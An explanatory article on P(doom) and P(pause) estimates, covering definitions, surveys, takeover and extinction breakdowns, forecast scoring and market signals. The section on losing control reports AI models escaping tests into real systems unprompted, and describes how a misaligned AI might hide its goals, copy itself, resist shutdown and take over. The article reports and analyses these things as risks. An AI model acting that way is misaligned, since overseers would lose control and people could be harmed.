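# P(doom) and P(pause): estimating the chances of an AI catastrophe and of a coordinated pause

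## What are P(doom) and P(pause)?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control or prospects. P(pause) is the probability that the main AI powers agree to halt or hold back frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) and keep to the agreement for a stated time. AI researchers have exchanged P(doom) estimates for years, but many other people first came across the idea in September 2026.

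On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put his own probability above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Axios reported the exchange the next day in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, a news report by the British radio station Gaydio, says Hubinger called the risk from present models low and was worried about AI that builds smarter versions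 of itself.

Hubinger's number is for extinction by around September 2036, a narrower outcome than many uses of P(doom) cover. He gave 10% as a minimum, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%. As the news site GDN Online pointed out, he did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Taken at face value, the figure covers every way the decade might go, including futures in which nobody builds superintelligence and futures in which governments stop the attempt. A person who expects governments to step in should therefore give a lower P(doom) than someone who holds the same views about the technology but expects no one to stop.

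### What kind of probability this is

A value of P(doom) is a *credence*, a degree of belief stated as a probability. For example, someone at a bus stop might be 80% sure that the bus hasn't gone yet. The bus either has gone or hasn't, and the 80% reflects how much that person knows. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with a figure that the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records in 1662: roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat Graunt's calculation, but P(doom) can't be calculated that way because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* makes the same distinction, and adds that "doom" sounds like fate, while the figure is only the chance that the catastrophe happens.

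People can hold a credence on good grounds or on hardly any. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, gives a P(doom) of 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". People in AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but people outside them hear odds at which almost nobody would board a plane. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) attributes much of the alarm to this gap. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that the public takes the figure for an expert estimate when no field has a record of making such estimates.

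A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given another, written P(A|B). A commuter might have a 5% chance of arriving late on an ordinary morning and a 90% chance given that the train is cancelled. Much confusion about P(doom) comes from dropping the "given". In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King lists several things people mean by the term. Some are plain forecasts with different deadlines, and others assume that superintelligence, or AI of roughly human generality, already exists. The two kinds of figure fit together like this, with S standing for "someone builds superintelligence within ten years":

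P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom|S) + P(not S) × P(doom|not S)

Suppose Anna and Ben both ignore the chance of catastrophe without S. Anna thinks S is 50% likely and puts the chance of catastrophe given S at 20%, so her P(doom) is 10%. Ben thinks S is only 20% likely but puts the chance of catastrophe given S at 50%, so his is also 10%. They would still disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy, because Ben thinks S is much more dangerous than Anna does.

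*Elicitation* is a procedure for getting people to state their credences carefully and comparably. A builder asked whether a kitchen will be ready by June will often say yes, but the answer may well change if the builder first lists what usually goes wrong and then names a date worth betting on. Answers about AI also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, found in 2022 that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If losing control is one route to the severe outcome, it cannot be more likely than all the routes combined, so at least part of the difference comes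 from how the question was asked.

A summary of many people's P(doom) answers may give the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose five commutes take 10, 15, 20, 25 and 180 minutes. The *median*, the middle value, is 20 minutes. The *mean*, the sum divided by five, is 50 minutes, which is longer than four of the five commutes. P(doom) answers are similarly lopsided, with many low values and a few very high ones. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, so a writer can make the risk sound lower or higher by choosing which figure to quote.

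### Why some researchers expect to lose control

The worry arises because companies train these systems on data and feedback but have no reliable way to check what goals the training has produced. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Such a system might become far more capable than its overseers, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the job of building better AI. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. If the system's goals had come out somewhat wrong, it would therefore have reason to hide this, copy itself and resist being switched off, even without any hatred of people. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects that superintelligence built without more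 robust alignment would escape human control for good, and that most people could die as a result.

There is some evidence for the early steps of this argument. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other in the summer of 2026, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems. Marks stressed that nobody had asked the models to do that. The incidents bear on whether AI systems take harmful steps that no one requested, but much less on whether a system could take power and hold it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

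Sceptics mostly attack the step to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport answered the Anthropic researchers that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough. He argues that saying the models will work out the rest dodges the technical question. He blames the summer's break-ins on negligence, and expects more "cyber mayhem" of that sort rather than catastrophe. Magnus Vinding probably makes the stronger objection in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argues that machines already help to improve machines, but as parts of an enormous collection of tools, and that each new tool usually joins the collection instead of replacing it. If he is right, a brilliant program would still depend on chip factories, power stations and slow experiments,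 and could not outpace the economy around it.

Newport's confidence is hard to share after the past year. A reader replying under his essay noted that frontier models scored no better than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Solving a benchmark isn't superintelligence, but such fast progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs are "many, many key technical innovations away". Fast progress is less of a problem for Vinding's argument, which doesn't depend on AI staying weak. But that argument is mainly about speed, and people could still lose control slowly unless they use the extra time to prevent it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, and that some or all of the risks he describes may never materialise.

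### From a blog comment to the evening news

The term "p(doom)" seems to have started with a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, the main discussion site of the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested that predictions of doom attract attention, as the astronomer Martin Rees's had when he gave a probability of 0.5 in a book. Tyler meant the end of the world from any cause, and the narrower sense of doom caused by AI came later. For more than a decade the term stayed a half-joking shorthand among rationalists and some AI researchers.

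The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Hinton left Google and began to warn about the technology. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10% to 20% (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). Interviewers began asking prominent people for their estimates, and others collected the answers. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, keeps a *List of p(doom) values* and warns that the people listed do not share a definition and often leave out the time limit. The estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

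By the time Coxon resigned, Hubinger's figure was ordinary among people who follow the subject. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had told an Oxford audience in May 2026 that AI still had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. The audience grew in September, when Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Critics suspected marketing, as Anthropic was weeks away from a share listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But prominent researchers with no stake in that listing had been saying similar things for years, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that several now backed the warning. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss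 of control in the very near term.

### The matching question about collective action

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had left out the essential question of what anyone should do about the risk. One common answer is to slow down, and many insiders say they want to. Clark told the Oxford students that humanity would be better off with more time. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has backed both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Yet on August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Marks says companies continue because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get there first. Each company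 could therefore prefer that everyone slow down but still refuse to do it alone.

P(pause) is the estimated probability that they will coordinate a pause. The term is much less settled than P(doom) and has no comparable history or literature. There are only scattered estimates, for events that differ in who must stop, what they must stop doing and for how long. A company suspending some of its own tests after an accident, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did that summer, does not count as a pause in this sense.

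Whatever the exact definition, a pause has to clear two separate hurdles. The powers must agree to it, and then they must sustain it:

P(pause) = P(agree) × P(sustain|agree)

If someone thinks an agreement is 30% likely to be signed and, once signed, 40% likely to hold for the stated time, their P(pause) is 12%. (These numbers are invented too.) Quoting the 30% as the chance of a pause would be a serious mistake, and an easy one to make, because a signing is much more visible than years of compliance.

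Whether states will agree to a pause depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds in a model that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the state considers losing control bad enough relative to the other stakes. As evidence of growing concern since 2023, the paper cites an open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew about 60% support in polling, and a declaration on catastrophic risks from frontier AI that 28 countries signed at a British summit. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since neither a poll answer nor a declaration of concern obliges anyone to stop a training run. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty, the United States and China are not yet worried enough to halt. The British politician Darren Jones cited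 Hubinger's post in a letter urging Prime Minister Andy Burnham to seek a new multinational treaty on AI.

Sustaining a pause is a different problem from agreeing to one. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit their strategic weapons, but such agreements are rare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China promise in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, even if both sides fully comply. A secret project that starts late in the pause therefore has more computing power than one that starts early and needs less time to reach the point where everyone else stopped, which would make the fifth year harder to police than the first.

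## What counts as doom, and how much does the wording matter?

Anyone who gives a P(doom) has made four choices, often without mentioning them: which outcome counts as doom, when it has to happen by, which causes count, and what to assume about how people will respond to the danger. People with the same beliefs can give very different numbers if they make different choices.

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humans for good. If that happens, she thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone dies, and she sees no other route to extinction by AI. She also gives 10% to disempowerment without a takeover, in which people survive but gradually and permanently hand control of their future to machines. Her beliefs give these figures:

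P(extinction) = 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

P(takeover) = 20%

P(takeover or other disempowerment) = 20% + 10% = 30%

Carla can truthfully report 5%, 20% or 30% as her P(doom). Someone who hears 5% from her on Monday and 30% on Tuesday may well think something alarming happened overnight.

The wording can also make people misread each other. In a reader's comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an imaginary Alice says 90% because she expects disempowerment, and Bob says 5% because he has extinction in mind. Bob expects disempowerment too, but accepts it in exchange for having AI. Alice concludes that he thinks disempowerment is unlikely, so she misses that they really disagree about whether having AI is worth it.

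### From takeover to extinction

In April 2023 Christiano published a breakdown of his own views, after some listeners had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. And he gave 46% to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years. These events overlap, but his figures roughly divide into outcomes that don't:

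| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, but most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Neither of these, but the future is permanently damaged, for example by a lasting dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

In May 2023, one headline gave Christiano's chance of doom as 50% and another gave 10% to 20%. Both were fair reports of what he believed. He asked readers to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next, so the difference between his 20% and his 22% isn't meaningful. His 11% and 46% do differ meaningfully, because the larger figure covers everything in the smaller one plus three other outcomes.

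None of these figures is for extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of living people in expectation and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. "In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, so an even chance of everyone or nobody dying would also give 50%.

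Greenblatt's definitions are unusually exact. In a takeover, misaligned AIs (AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions) seize effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human's death within 300 years. Death includes altering people's minds without their consent so drastically that they become very different people, but not copying a mind onto a computer with the person's consent. Someone who regards such copying as death could accept Greenblatt's whole forecast and still report a higher chance of extinction.

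Greenblatt expects survivors because even a very slight motive to keep humans alive might be enough. Sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. AIs with total power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of that expansion, which might go as far as boiling the oceans. Greenblatt thinks a slight motive is about 85% likely, with a 20% chance that it fails to save people anyway, for instance because rival AIs are racing to industrialize. That gives roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a motive exists and is enough.

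After some adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5% for killing during the takeover, for a total of around 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

The estimate depends mostly on the 85%, which is easy to doubt. One commenter on the post puts the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. The commenter argues that if developers could instil real concern for humans, they would probably have prevented the takeover in the first place. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back, so a takeover would probably end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction. He expects about 89% of people to die.

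Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and says that moderate disagreements like this shouldn't change what anyone does, since humans lose control either way. That is fair as policy advice, but the choice matters a lot to anyone who uses P(doom) to mean extinction. If Carla replaced her 25% with 80%, her chance of extinction would rise from 5% to 16%, even though her estimate of the chance of a takeover stayed the same.

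### Deadlines, causes and the human response

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table that records what each person was estimating, lists the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, from 2020, as the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Hubinger's similar figure is far more alarming because it covers only extinction and only ten years. Other deadlines are harder to compare. Christiano's 2023 estimate covers the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, so a delay in building it would also move the deadline. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future.

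People also disagree about which causes to include. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment and from systemic risks that no single actor intends, such as growing dependence on machines. It also separates existential risks from catastrophes that affect about a tenth of humanity but allow recovery. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI is the means of extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The author uses "p(doom)" only for the 2.6%, but a reader who wants to know the chance that AI ends human control needs both numbers.

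One person's beliefs can yield very different values of P(doom), depending on what counts as doom. The forecaster Peter Wildeford once divided the century's possible outcomes into 13 scenarios, which AI Impacts reproduces. He has since revised his estimates, but at the time he put the total chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 25%. Counting only unaligned, rogue AI gives 14%, most of it from scenarios in which a single system takes control of the world. The rest of the total came from people seizing power with AI and from well-behaved AI that helps humanity abuse animals or digital minds on a vast scale. Human extinction through AI came to only 1.2%. He left nuclear war out of his AI total, whereas PauseAI counts a nuclear war caused by AI as a form of doom.

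An estimate can depend as much on how people are assumed to respond as on which outcome counts as doom. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave gave a 60% to 70% chance that AI would cause a significant risk of harm if nobody worked on safety. His estimate fell to 30% to 40% with a middling effort and 10% to 20% with the best possible effort. Christiano's 2023 figures assumed that people would do their best to prevent a takeover. In reply to a reader, he said that the chance of a takeover by AI that humans had built would rise from 15% to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. But he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption, because companies want products that behave well and it is hard to separate ordinary business from safety policy.

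Christiano's statements in November 2026 are easy to misread without these conditions. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he called a takeover in the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. In a lecture in Toronto a week earlier, he had described a takeover as something like a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He had also given "maybe 20 percent" to a broader event, in which AI misalignment stops his listeners from living normally within a year because of death, enslavement or collateral damage.

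So Christiano gave 10%, 20% and 50% within about a week without necessarily contradicting himself. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, opened by saying that a coin toss may be "the best odds we get" for averting a takeover over the next year or so. That is close to the reverse of what Christiano said, since his 50% was for the most reckless path. His figure also covered a longer period. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives that period as three years and keeps the condition that the labs take no proactive steps.

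Christiano has also become more worried. His 2026 estimate of 10% is lower than the 22% he gave for a takeover in 2023, but it covers a single year. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) attributed the new urgency to the recent growth in AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment.

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, would rather people stopped exchanging these numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a separate probability for each course of action. He suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would reveal more about how they think the danger works, but the question also needs a threshold. One reader replying to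 the post asks whether the policy has to bring the chance of extinction down to 10%, 1% or zero.

### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 of them answered. He asked the same people two versions of a question about how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One version gave the cause as humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and the other as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

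The median answer was 20% to the question about research and 30% to the question about AI systems' behaviour. The means were about 30% and 40%. Some respondents gave the same answer to both questions, while others gave answers that were much further apart. One answered 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

The respondents' comments are probably more informative than the averages, because they show that people read the same question in different ways, even though Bensinger had added explanatory notes and his respondents worked on AI risk professionally. One respondent answered 50% to the question about AI systems but said the answer was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the words literally. A third wondered whether a future far better than the present should count as a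 disaster because it could have been better still, and tried to "split the difference".

The survey is a limited test of how wording affects answers. Its two questions describe different events, so a careful person could reasonably give them different probabilities. Respondents also saw both questions together, which may have encouraged them either to separate their answers or to keep them consistent. A better experiment would describe one event in different words to randomly chosen groups. The low response rate matters less here than it would in an estimate of the whole field's beliefs, because the same 44 people answered both questions.

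### Why lists of P(doom) mislead

PauseAI's list of P(doom) values includes the mean answer of "44 AI safety researchers in 2021", evidently Bensinger's respondents. They had given probabilities that the future would lose much of its potential value, with no deadline. In the list their answer appears alongside forecasts of extinction and takeover. Estimates that public figures have given differ just as much in what they cover:

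| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity, which he calls less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade of September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% | The lower figure is his all-things-considered view, the higher his independent impression |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
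| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | Doom if someone creates superintelligence |
| Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist | 5–50% | Depends on the definition of doom |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | AI takeover if very powerful AI arrives soon |

Karnofsky said he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go below 10% or above 90%, so his entry isn't really an estimate. In 2023, Aaronson gave a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role" in human extinction. His October 2026 range covers all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays some causal part. We can't tell from the two answers how much his mind has changed, because they are about different events.

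Even a careful list can lose such details. A 2024 version of the PauseAI list included a note that Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "specifically means AI takeover", but the note has since disappeared. The entry for the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, does have a note that his chance of avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause". The list also ranks the estimates against Russian roulette, weekly BASE jumping for a year and the yearly risk of a shark attack, which makes the estimates look like measurements on one scale.

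Different definitions can't explain every gap between estimates. Changing the definition changes Carla's answer by a factor of six and Aaronson's by a factor of ten, but Yampolskiy's 99.99% is about 10,000 times LeCun's figure, so those two plainly disagree about AI. Definitions could, however, account for the whole gap between one person's 10% and another's 30%.

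## How can forecasts of human extinction be scored and combined?

To score an ordinary forecast, people agree on a definition and a deadline, wait, and compare the forecast with what happened. Two formulas are standard for yes-or-no events, with *r* standing for the probability the forecaster reported:

Brier score = (r − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Logarithmic score = ln(r) if the event happens, or ln(1 − r) if it doesn't

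A lower Brier score is better. A logarithmic score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

Both formulas are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Suppose Maya believes rain is 70% likely. If she reports a probability r, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r², which is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports either 90% or 50%. For any belief p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so it gets worse as r moves further from p. The logarithmic score has the same property: Maya expects −0.61 if she reports 70% and −0.76 if she reports 90%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between r and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because Maya's expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4r and she would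 do best by reporting 100%.

Scoring rules such as the Brier score fail for extinction because forecasts can be scored only if people survive. Suppose Maya thinks humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct by 2040, and she reports a probability of r. If people survive, her Brier score is r², where lower is better. If they don't, nobody is left to score her. She therefore does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes.

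Forecasts with a deadline of 2100 are hard to reward, even for disasters that leave survivors, because few of today's forecasters will be alive to collect a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, therefore proposed also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *reciprocal scoring*, an organiser splits people with good forecasting records into two groups that don't communicate. Each person forecasts the event, and the organiser pays more the closer that forecast comes to the other group's median, so nobody has to wait until 2100 to score it. The organiser hopes that people who expect the other group to look hard for the truth will earn the most by doing the same.

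Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster would gain by being the only one to change their answer. The lazy options are ruled out if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and if everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer.

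That last assumption is hard to defend for AI risk, where careful people reach very different answers. A forecaster who privately believes 30% but expects the other group's median to be 3% scores best by reporting 3%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other. They also discuss private information, laziness and collusion, and recommend large teams, visible discussion and anonymous membership. Large teams help because a forecaster who finds an obscure but important article can assume that someone on the other team has probably found it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of seeing the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

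In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy. Another could win it for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record on short-run questions. A third group's prizes went to winners drawn at random. The median scores (lower is better) were −0.53 for accuracy, −0.52 for matching the panel and −0.34 for the random draw. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

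This is good evidence that people work harder when they expect a score, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself, because the participants weren't trying to predict people who were also trying to predict them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the design was closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted outside panel supplies the target.

A second study did use two teams, each of about a dozen excellent forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated American deaths from COVID-19 and the effect of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But both teams underestimated deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died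 by the end of that September.

The organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risk also asked participants to predict each other's answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' answers best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7%. This does not show that the lower figure is better founded, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In a group whose typical answer is low, anyone with a high estimate will tend to predict the group badly, whether or not they are right about extinction.

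### Watching for early signs

Another approach is to ask about earlier events that should happen if the danger is real. Forecasters can give a probability that an AI system will cause a specific harm by 2030, and in 2030 an organiser can score them in the usual way. However, the score covers only these earlier events, and someone could forecast all of them correctly and still be wrong about what they imply for human survival.

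The choice of indicators also matters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's method for finding useful ones. An interviewer first asks a person how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The person then names plausible earlier events that would change that probability a lot, often one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. These events form the branches of a *conditional tree*. Question writers turn each event into an *operationalisation*, a definition precise enough that observers could agree whether it happened. Finally, forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how likely extinction would be if it occurred.

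Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10%, and an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030 would raise that estimate to 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The logarithmic score can measure how much the forecaster would learn from finding out. At 10%, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.325 on the extinction question. Once the forecaster knows whether the event happened, the expected score averages −0.281, so learning the answer removes about 14% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. If an event would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, learning whether it happens removes less than 1%.

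McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by a percentage of this kind, which they call *value of information*. They drew 75 questions from 24 interviews and had eight superforecasters rate a selection. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. A question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6%. The best of the popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms scored under 0.3%.

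The interviews clearly produced better questions, but even the best one would remove only about 6% of these forecasters' uncertainty. The ratings also come from a tiny sample, and many of the high scores depend heavily on one person's strong opinion. They rely on people predicting how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the events happen or fail to happen. An indicator also need not be a cause, so a law against one warning sign might do nothing about the risk, just as disconnecting a smoke alarm doesn't put out a fire.

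Worried and sceptical forecasters also look for different signs. The superforecasters, who on average put extinction by AI at about 0.25%, would raise that estimate roughly 13-fold if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life. A group of worried experts, who averaged 17%, would only about double theirs. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split, in which the worried group's most informative questions tended to concern alignment, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies or demonstrations of harm. If 2030 passes uneventfully, one side might therefore be much more reassured than the other.

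### Why a market cannot price extinction

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event is 40% likely can expect to profit by buying it, and such trades tend to pull the price towards the traders' probability. But a contract on human extinction would pay only if nobody were left to collect. A bet against extinction wins in every future where money is still useful, so the price of a "yes" contract should fall to about zero even if every trader thinks extinction is likely. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is largely why the big exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi had no such market.

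The same post shows that the problem spreads to other contracts. A trader cares only about futures in which the contract pays out, so for any event E the break-even price is

P(E|no extinction) = P(E) × P(no extinction|E) / P(no extinction)

Suppose traders put the chance of an AI treaty by 2035 at 40% and the chance of extinction by then at 30%, or 10% if there is a treaty. They should pay up to 0.40 × 0.90 / 0.70, or 51 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if there is a treaty, because they can use the payout only if humanity survives. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will overestimate the treaty's chances by 11 points. If the two extinction risks are 10% and 5%, the price is 42 cents. The distortion is usually too small to matter for contracts that settle within a year or so, because the risk of extinction is lower over a shorter period.

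The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, which would rise in price as people grew more afraid of a disaster. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* objects that people who bet on a disaster make money only if it happens. Someone who correctly puts the risk at 5% will therefore lose 19 times out of 20, without a long series of similar bets in which to recover the losses. A ticket would also be worthless if AI killed the people in the refuges too, so its price would not reflect the risk of extinction itself.

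A loan lets someone who expects doom bet on it without having to collect winnings afterwards. They can borrow $100 now, spend it, and repay the lender only if the world survives. A borrower who gives the world a 10% chance of ending before the loan falls due should be willing to promise to repay up to about $111, ignoring ordinary interest. If enough people reasoned like this, their borrowing would push up interest rates across the economy.

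### What interest rates might reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already reflect what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save. People who expect to be far richer have little reason to save either, because an extra dollar will mean less to them later. Both groups would save less or borrow more, and rates would rise. A standard version of the relationship is

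real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which is where Chow and colleagues set the threshold for AI that transforms the economy, would take it to 31%.

In the original January 2023 version of the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either such AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. They have since supported the link between growth and rates with data from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing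 why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

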